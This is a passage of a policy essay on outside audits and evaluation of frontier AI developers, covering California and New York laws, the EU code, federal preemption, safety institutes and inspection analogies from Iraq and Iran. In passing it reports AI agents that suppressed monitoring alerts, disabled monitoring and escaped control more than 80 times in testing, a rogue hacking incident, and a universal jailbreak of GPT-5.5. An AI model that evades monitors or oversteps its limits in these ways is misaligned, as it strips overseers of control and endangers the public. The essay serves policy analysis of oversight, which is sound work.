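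The version that passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would instead have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 to check whether they were following the bill's safety requirements. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material, and would have had to report violations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would have published the report, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could have requested the full text. An auditor who recklessly broke the rules would have risked a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation.

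The August version would have started audits two years earlier, but it no longer gave the auditor any power over a release. After a critical report, the attorney general could have sued and asked a court to order changes. The main fine would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. Otherwise, a company that ignored part of its safety protocol would have risked a court order and bad publicity.

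The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments that would drop the new agency and limit the state's power to act before harm occurred, and the August version largely met these requests. Without the Frontier Model Division, no state body would have been responsible for accrediting auditors, although another agency would have written rules for their work.

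Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but rejected "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis". He also objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The audit requirement failed with the rest of the bill, though Newsom had not objected to it in particular.

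### How SB 53 lost its audit

Newsom then asked a group of experts for a policy framework. Their June 2025 report recommended outside assessments, among other measures, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the audit in an early version of SB 53 as part of the report's "trust but verify" approach.

On 16 July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved SB 53 9 to 0 after adding annual third-party audits, despite objections from the technology industry. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said companies would define their own safety protocols, publish them and then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). An auditor would have checked whether companies followed their protocols. According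 to the committee's analysis for that meeting, *SB 53* (2025), the first audits were set for 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

The amended version of 5 September no longer included the audit requirement. A later edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, lists the requirement's removal first among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it. The list does not show which of these groups asked for the audit requirement to be removed. Anthropic supported the bill.

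Three less noticed changes between July and September affected evaluators more immediately than the loss of an audit that was still more than four years away:

- The July text required a developer to publish how much time and access an outside assessor had before a release, and any limits on the assessor's work or its right to disclose information. The September text required only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.
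- In July, a developer could not use a contract to stop an organisation that assessed catastrophic risk for it from taking certain concerns to the attorney general. By September the whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors.
- The July text made developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models. Under the September text they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

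The first of these would have required OpenAI to publish how long Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is still uncertain. The second would have protected METR in some cases if it reported to the attorney general, regardless of its non-disclosure agreements.

Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It still requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and forbids materially false statements about such risk. A developer that redacts one of these documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Evaluators in the summer pilot at OpenAI did not obtain even these terms.

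SB 53 lets each company decide how much outside testing its framework promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older document contains a conditional commitment to work with outside evaluators. The new one, which OpenAI can be fined for breaking, states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", so an auditor could not find OpenAI in breach of that sentence even if it had never consulted anyone.

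### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began with an audit requirement. In a July 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this requirement arguably the most significant difference between RAISE and SB 53. The committee seems to have relied on an earlier draft, because the text that New York's legislature had passed in June apparently no longer included the requirement.

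Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It relies on published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office, and does not require an annual outside audit.

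Hochul's argument for matching California was reasonable, since a company can follow one set of rules more easily than two. But when states copy each other's laws, they also copy what those laws leave out. Once California had dropped its audit requirement, one in New York would have been an extra burden for companies in only that state.

### Illinois, California's auditor bills and the EU

Illinois has gone further than either state. In April 2026, the audit research institute AVERI endorsed an Illinois proposal because it built on SB 53 and RAISE by verifying that companies complied with their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The bill Illinois adopted, SB 315, requires annual audits starting in 2028, two years before the audit requirement that California deleted would have begun.

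California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on the registration of auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a version of the bill under which auditors would, from 2027, have to enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and provide details of their methods before conducting a "covered audit". The state would also keep reports about auditors while they were enrolled and for ten years afterwards. These reports could expose careless audit firms, which is useful when companies choose their own auditors.

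However, that version defined a covered audit as one required by another state law. SB 53 does not require audits, so such a register would not by itself require OpenAI or Anthropic to be audited. SB 813 also began as a voluntary scheme. As introduced in 2025, it would have given developers who obtained outside certification a defence in some lawsuits. California is building a supply of auditors without requiring the largest AI developers to hire them.

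The European Union's threshold is a tenth of California's. By default, the AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Regulators can also consider other measures, such as the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the threshold. The Act requires developers to evaluate these models but does not require outside evaluation.

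The EU's code of practice goes further for companies that choose to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or the developer began looking early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception responds to the same shortage of auditors that worried California's legislators, but it keeps the duty for any developer that can find an evaluator. A developer might be tempted to search half-heartedly, so regulators will have to check how hard it tried.

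| | Who is covered | Outside review | Who selects the reviewer | What is published | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Annual audit from 2026 | The developer | Redacted audit report | Court orders; fines mainly after harm or imminent danger |
| SB 53 | Most duties: developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | None required | The developer, if it uses one | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law |
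| RAISE Act, final version | Large developers, much as in SB 53 | No annual audit | Not applicable | Safety plan | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act with the code | Models above 10^25 operations by default | Independent evaluation for signatories, with exceptions | The developer | Summaries, where they help to reduce the risk | Orders to correct the problem; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

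The exemptions matter as much as the thresholds. SB 1047 would not have applied where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes both lawful federal government activity and harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. The EU maximum is for serious breaches, and an unfavourable evaluation alone is not a breach. But the EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, so it need not rely entirely on an evaluator the developer has picked.

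### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state laws. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than the federal rule does, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less. A federal ceiling on audit rules could block Illinois's audits before they begin.

Congress has so far rejected the broadest proposal to block state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, as noted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme.

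In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers. Requiring an audit of how a company trains and guards its models would probably count as regulating development.

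In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that some state AI laws are already "impliedly preempted". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these federal moves is a statute. EPIC's basic objection is sound because a president cannot repeal a state law by signing an order. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress.

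A lawsuit may influence a state even before a court rules on it. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version dropped what a privacy group called "many important safety and testing requirements". Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law from the day he signed it, so the state might have weakened it even without the lawsuits.

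A federal law could also strengthen outside review. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and developers that failed to comply could have been fined up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems.

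Auditors would have had more access under that draft than under any agreement of autumn 2026. But the audit duty would have expired with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed it, so each developer would have gone through about six audits by then. The bargain would have been good for people who expect the most dangerous developments within those three years, but worse for those who expect them later, because states might have built no oversight of their own in the meantime.

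Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and one clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them for risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. In Illinois, the clause's effect would depend on what counts as "new", because the legislature has already created an audit duty that companies do not yet have to meet.

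On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns this clause into a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released a full text.

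A federal floor may be hard to apply. Suppose federal law required companies to be audited every six months against their own safety plans, and a state required a yearly audit against a stricter outside standard. A court might have to decide whether the state's less frequent but more demanding audit was "more protective".

As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrode state AI laws. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November and were due to take control in January. Even so, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither a Utah legislator nor the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

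### Cost, duplication and immature standards

CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives almost no information about the cost of annual audits for a few large developers.

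If an audit took 20 specialists a full year at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million. For a company with $100 million in revenue, the original threshold in the July 2025 amendments to SB 53, this would be a heavy burden at 10 percent of revenue. It would be 2 percent at the final threshold of $500 million, and only 0.02 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. California's legislators had already addressed much of the cost argument by raising the threshold, but they also deleted the audit requirement.

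Schruers also argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. That is a fair point about privacy or age-verification laws, which can apply to almost any website, but a weak argument against audit duties that apply only to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

The objection that audits duplicate each other is stronger. A developer could face a federal audit every six months, an annual one in Illinois and an independent evaluation under the European code, all drawing on the same few safety experts. Legislators can reduce the overlap without abolishing any of the duties. OpenAI wrote a single framework for both SB 53 and the European code, and SB 53 already lets a state agency accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. One audit team could likewise write one report for several authorities. Some repetition is also worth keeping, because a second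 team can check the first team's work.

Schruers said that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He is right that no accepted method exists for judging whether a model is safe enough. But the audit in SB 53 would have checked whether a company was following its own published protocol. An auditor doesn't need an industry safety standard to check whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether a named executive approved a release. Such an audit would be of little use if the protocol was vague, although the auditor could report that it was.

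The shortage of qualified auditors was a good reason to delay the duty, as the July version did. Removing the duty altogether gave firms less reason to train auditors, which may have prolonged the shortage. A date as late as 2030 is also risky, because legislators who have just passed an audit law may see no need for a stronger or earlier one.

Utah may be the next state to decide on mandatory audits. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, told the same panel as Schruers that lawmakers were considering them, along with ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Lawmakers also want to avoid expanding the government. Preventing conflicts of interest is in tension with that aim, because if companies didn't choose their own auditors, another body would have to assign them.

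### How the safety institutes changed

The United States and the United Kingdom both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. These sums cover different periods and purposes, but the British government initially committed far more money.

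In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus more on serious threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Its subject matter narrowed, but it continued its main function of testing unreleased models, including OpenAI's most capable ones.

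The American change affected the institute's purpose more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and presented the change as a break with that practice. CAISI would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers and examine risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The department also told it to evaluate foreign AI systems and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

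CAISI could therefore find a serious danger in an American model while its department was telling foreign governments not to regulate the company that made it. The two tasks are compatible if CAISI publishes its test results even when they are unfavorable to American companies. There is no public evidence that it has suppressed a result for this reason, but the arrangement gives its leaders a motive to play down unfavorable results.

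The choice of those leaders has also been unstable. The first director left in February 2025. In April 2026 the department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then changed its mind while he was already joining. It chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had experience managing a large scientific agency, the Energy Department's Office of Science, and Burns's past employers could have raised questions about his independence. Even so, staff and companies had little way of knowing what the institute's priorities would be from one month to the next.

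CAISI has gained functions too. By May 2026 it was entering new voluntary agreements with developers to test for national security risks, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised concerns about AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the administration was considering a rule requiring government clearance before certain models were released. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the government's review of new drugs. The White House Accord that followed in September did not include such a rule.

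The House draft of June 2026 would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, about ten times its predecessor's first annual budget. The legal status matters as much as the money, because a Commerce Secretary can rewrite CAISI's current mandate with an announcement, as Lutnick did, but could not rewrite one set by Congress.

Both institutes can still examine only what companies choose to show them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model largely to American organisations but made an exception for the UK institute. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried that they had fallen behind. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks from attack, reportedly lacked access even though the UK institute had it.

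### The GPT-5.5 dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month. The UK institute had found that it was the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. OpenAI made a version available to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

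The institute also tested those safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not run proper tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

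Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, slightly overstated the problem when he concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Outside testers had worked on the final version, though their results reached the public through OpenAI. The institute had found the original flaw and was best placed to confirm independently that the company had repaired it. Hashim acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might work, and that OpenAI could still catch misuse by monitoring accounts.

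Voluntary access let government experts test a powerful model, find a serious weakness, prompt a repair and make the finding public. None of this would have happened if OpenAI had refused to cooperate. The arrangement failed at the next stage, because the institute could not require a second test and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for one.

A second test would probably have been quick, since the first took six hours of expert red teaming. The institute also could not finish all its tests of GPT-6 Astra. A law could require developers to give the institute the final version of a model a few days before release and to disclose any unfinished tests. The institute would not need the power to block the release.

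Developers can also fairly complain that safeguards change until the last days before a launch, so a company that had to repeat every public institute test after every change might never finish. A rule could address this by requiring repeat tests only for flaws that the institute had already reported as serious.

### Attorneys general as overseers of OpenAI

Unlike testing institutes and evaluators, state attorneys general can demand documents and sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware became overseers of OpenAI in October 2025, when they allowed it to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In exchange, OpenAI made 20 concessions. When the new company's directors make decisions on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity,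 not shareholders' profits.

The nonprofit that controls the company kept a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that no one had resisted. No evaluator under contract has had this authority over releases.

The committee may lack the means to use it well. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The committee's members serve part-time. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director that the agreements require within a year. Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring and is not neutral, but OpenAI could easily correct these specific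 claims if they were wrong.

The attorneys general had received complaints earlier. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026 to reopen the deal, citing new evidence from a trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its agreements with four outside assessors. He alleged that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law. No court has ruled on the claims.

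The investigation has already revealed information that voluntary oversight had not. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. By comparison, METR and Redwood Research's investigation covered a single attack.

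Bonta wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the orders are likely to matter more than the fines.

Published accounts of these demands do not mention an independent monitor, an outsider whom a court appoints to check whether a company obeys its order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The monitoring systems would be OpenAI's own, used to watch its agents. A settlement or a later order could still include an independent monitor. A monitor with access to internal records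 would have a much more secure position than any of the four November assessors, because OpenAI could not end the arrangement by itself.

Even a legally required reviewer can miss a great deal. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC required it to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy controls every two years. Its assessor, PwC, judged the controls effective for a period that ended in February 2017. By then Facebook knew that data from tens of millions of users had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The public did not learn the full story until 2018.

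OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. In a statement to the Associated Press, reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he mentioned independent reports among the steps OpenAI had taken since July. The company can thus use its cooperation with METR and Redwood in its defence.

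The suit could also discourage such cooperation. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because a candid report can become evidence against the company, a developer's lawyers may now advise it to write less down and show evaluators less. A court or legislature could reduce this effect by lowering fines for companies that disclose promptly. Complete immunity for anything disclosed would be a mistake, because companies could then escape responsibility for the worst incidents by reporting them first.

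## Conditions under which oversight weakens

Immunity would give developers one less reason to hide incidents, but a developer that fears a damaging report can also avoid one by showing evaluators less. Whether it does so depends on who controls access, whether evaluators need to return, whether anyone can punish it for refusing access, and whether the public would notice.

### The argument

The general argument has four premises:

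- The developer controls access to its internal models, records and staff.
- The overseer needs that access again, for its next assessment or its research.
- No one can penalise the developer for refusing.
- The public cannot see what the overseer left unexamined.

If all four conditions hold, oversight will tend to narrow when findings become damaging to the developer, even if nobody acts in bad faith. A lawyer worries about a lawsuit, a security team about a leak and a product manager about a launch date. Each asks for a small cut to the evaluator's scope, and nobody inside the company is responsible for defending it.

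The developer's choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that full access produces a damaging finding, and *F* the cost of that finding. If the developer cuts access enough to prevent the finding, it loses the benefit *B* of the evaluator's advice and pays any penalty *P*. Outsiders notice the cut with probability *v*, and the developer then loses *R* in reputation. Cutting access is cheaper when

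*pF* > *B* + *P* + *vR*.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to cut an evaluator's access (the figures here are invented). If access continues, there is a 20 percent chance of a finding that would cost the developer $500 million, so the expected cost is $100 million. Cutting access would lose advice worth $30 million and carry a 10 percent chance that outsiders notice, which would cost $400 million. With no penalty, the expected cost of cutting access is $70 million, so the developer saves $30 million by doing it. If outsiders were certain to notice, that cost would rise to $430 million and the developer would leave access alone. A $50 million penalty would also be enough without certain exposure, since it would raise the cost from $70 million to $120 million. But if the finding would cost $3 billion, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, the expected cost of keeping access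 is $600 million. The developer would then cut access even with both certain exposure and the penalty, which together bring the cost of cutting to only $480 million.

The formula omits the evaluator's need for future access because that need affects the evaluator's own behaviour. An evaluator that softens its reports to keep its access lowers *F*, which gives the developer less reason to cut oversight.

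### Objections to the premises

A developer controls only part of the evidence, because anyone can query a released model and an attorney general can demand documents. But outsiders who test a product without permission may face legal trouble. Freedom to Tinker reported that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protections for outside evaluators. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out there that security testers have rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, while his own practice with AI flaws was ad hoc. Safe harbors would make public products easier to examine, but they would not give anyone access to a developer's training records.

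An evaluator that needs to be invited back may still be critical, and Anthropic and OpenAI both invited METR back after critical reports. But any of the four companies in METR's exercise could decline to join the repeat it tentatively planned for late 2026. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Speaking to CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. METR's record cannot settle this, because an evaluator that is not invited back has no later reports to compare.

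A developer that refuses access may lose its reputation for safety even if it faces no formal penalty. Concern for reputation probably explains some of what OpenAI did in November. thezvi wrote that no one was forcing the company to bring in assessors, while ITPro wrote that political pressure had forced it to act. Both could be right, since public criticism can put strong pressure on a company without compelling it to do anything.

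The effect of investors is harder to predict. Someone about to buy shares has good reason to want an outside check on risks that could ruin the company, while someone about to sell may prefer that a bad finding come out later or not at all. Liability can also either encourage or discourage outside evaluation. A company that had turned evaluators away before an accident would look careless in court, but an evaluator's report can become evidence against the company.

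According to CNBC, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. This is some evidence against the idea that developers will escape scrutiny whenever they can. But OpenAI gives up little by supporting a requirement before it becomes law, and the requirement would also bind its competitors.

Evaluators can sometimes complain publicly about a developer. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He said the company had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as "part of the training of one model", according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company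 planned to give. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he considered an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

This makes the dispute more serious than a complaint about limits Apollo had already accepted. METR's assessment was announced as covering the largest run, while Apollo's was meant to cover training, evaluations and internal use. If Meinke is right, OpenAI narrowed the pilot through its interpretation of the agreement, without changing the published text. But neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate, so the public cannot judge who is right.

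### Anthropic's decision to widen access

The best evidence against the conclusion is Anthropic's decision in October 2026 to give METR employee-level access. The decision followed METR's critical review in May and the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July, which should have made Anthropic more guarded if the argument is right. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings and let METR publicly question redactions, Reuters reported. It also encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News.

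One explanation is that a retreat would have been unusually conspicuous because Amodei had made his promise only a month earlier. Press attention may also have helped, since the talks loosened in the same week that Reuters was asking about them, but nothing published establishes this. In the formula, both the chance that people would notice a retreat and the resulting damage to Anthropic's reputation were high.

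It is also possible that METR's findings have not yet done Anthropic much harm. The company presents itself as careful, so being open to criticism helps its image. A finding that delayed a major release would be a harder test. If METR kept its access after several such findings, the argument would look much weaker, at least for companies that have staked their reputation on openness.

### Iraq and the presidential sites

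After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check most of this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear matters. The inspectors had a legal right to enter any site, but Iraq could physically keep them out. On 12 June 1996 the Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access. Iraq turned away another team the next day, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

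By early 1998 Iraq was keeping inspectors out of eight presidential sites, and the United States was threatening air strikes. On 23 February, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum in Baghdad with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. Iraq again promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", but senior diplomats would accompany inspectors at the eight sites. Inspections elsewhere would continue as before, according to the text attached to *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). The detailed procedures, which Annan sent to the Security Council with *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998), required at least two diplomats per team but made them observers. The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA still decided whether and when to enter.

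The inspectors had lost few of their formal powers, but the first visits, from 26 March to 2 April, went less well, judging by the report attached to Annan's (1998) *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*. About 71 inspectors visited roughly 1,000 buildings. Charles Duelfer, who led them, stressed that the visits were neither searches nor surprise inspections, since Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. His team found no documents or computers at the sites outside Baghdad. Iraq said it had emptied the buildings because it expected an attack, a plausible explanation after that winter's threats.

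Iraq also added restrictions that were not in the text. It insisted that a diplomat accompany inspectors into any building, and its escorts often outnumbered the inspectors by five to one. Some diplomats argued Iraq's side against the experts they were accompanying. Iraq bypassed Duelfer and took its objection to aerial photography to Annan, who eventually supported the inspectors. The two sides never settled how long access would last. General Amer Rashid, Iraq's oil minister, had a clause removed because it implied a continuing right to enter, and Duelfer warned that the question had "only been postponed".

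The Security Council could object to all this and impose penalties. In November 1997 it banned Iraqi officials responsible for obstruction from travelling, but Iraq responded the next day by expelling UNSCOM's American staff, according to UNSCOM. In March 1998 the Council endorsed the memorandum and threatened the "severest consequences" for a violation, in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. Penalties may have had some effect. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission* says that in May the chairman, Richard Butler, told the Council that Iraq had met his access requirements well enough for the travel ban to end.

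The improvement did not last. Iraq stopped disarmament inspections on 5 August, and in September the Council suspended its regular reviews of sanctions. On 31 October Iraq ended all dealings with UNSCOM and said it would not resume them until the Council reviewed the embargo and removed "American spies and agents" from the teams (Hafidh, *Iraq Suspends UNSCOM Monitoring*, 1998). American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq. In November, under threat of bombing, Iraq promised full cooperation. The IAEA then found that it had received the cooperation it needed (United Nations, *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*, 1998), but Butler reported that UNSCOM still could not do its disarmament work.

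The United States and Britain began bombing the next day. UNSCOM never returned, and the Council replaced it a year later with a new commission, whose inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002. In 2004 Duelfer, by then leading an American investigation, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles of banned weapons in 1991. Iraq had kept out inspectors whose findings might have helped clear it, and a developer with nothing serious to hide could make the same mistake.

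Iraq and AI developers are more comparable in how restrictions on oversight grew than in their circumstances. Iraq's disagreement about how long access would last resembles OpenAI's dispute with Apollo over scope, because in both cases the parties began work with different ideas of what they had agreed. Unlike any AI developer, Iraq was a defeated state under embargo, and its inspectors reported to governments that were threatening to bomb it.

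### Iran and the missing recordings

Iran accepted unusually close monitoring under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. Some of this monitoring was compulsory under its basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974. The rest was voluntary, including short-notice visits to undeclared sites and cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, so Iran could argue that it was getting nothing in return for the extra access.

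In February 2021 Iran stopped the voluntary measures. Under a temporary arrangement with the IAEA, the cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and would release them only if sanctions ended. In June 2022 the agency's board of 35 governments censured Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras. In 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Its safeguards agreement let it reject individual inspectors, so it could weaken the team without breaking that rule.

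The IAEA reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, their main components, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, meaning that it no longer had an unbroken record of what existed and where it was. It did not expect to be able to restore that record. Even unlimited access later would not have shown what the workshops produced while no camera was running.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which it accused of helping to justify the attacks. The IAEA could then no longer verify Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it estimated at about 440 kilograms. That was enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. By November 2025 inspectors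 had returned to several undamaged sites but not to the three the United States had bombed.

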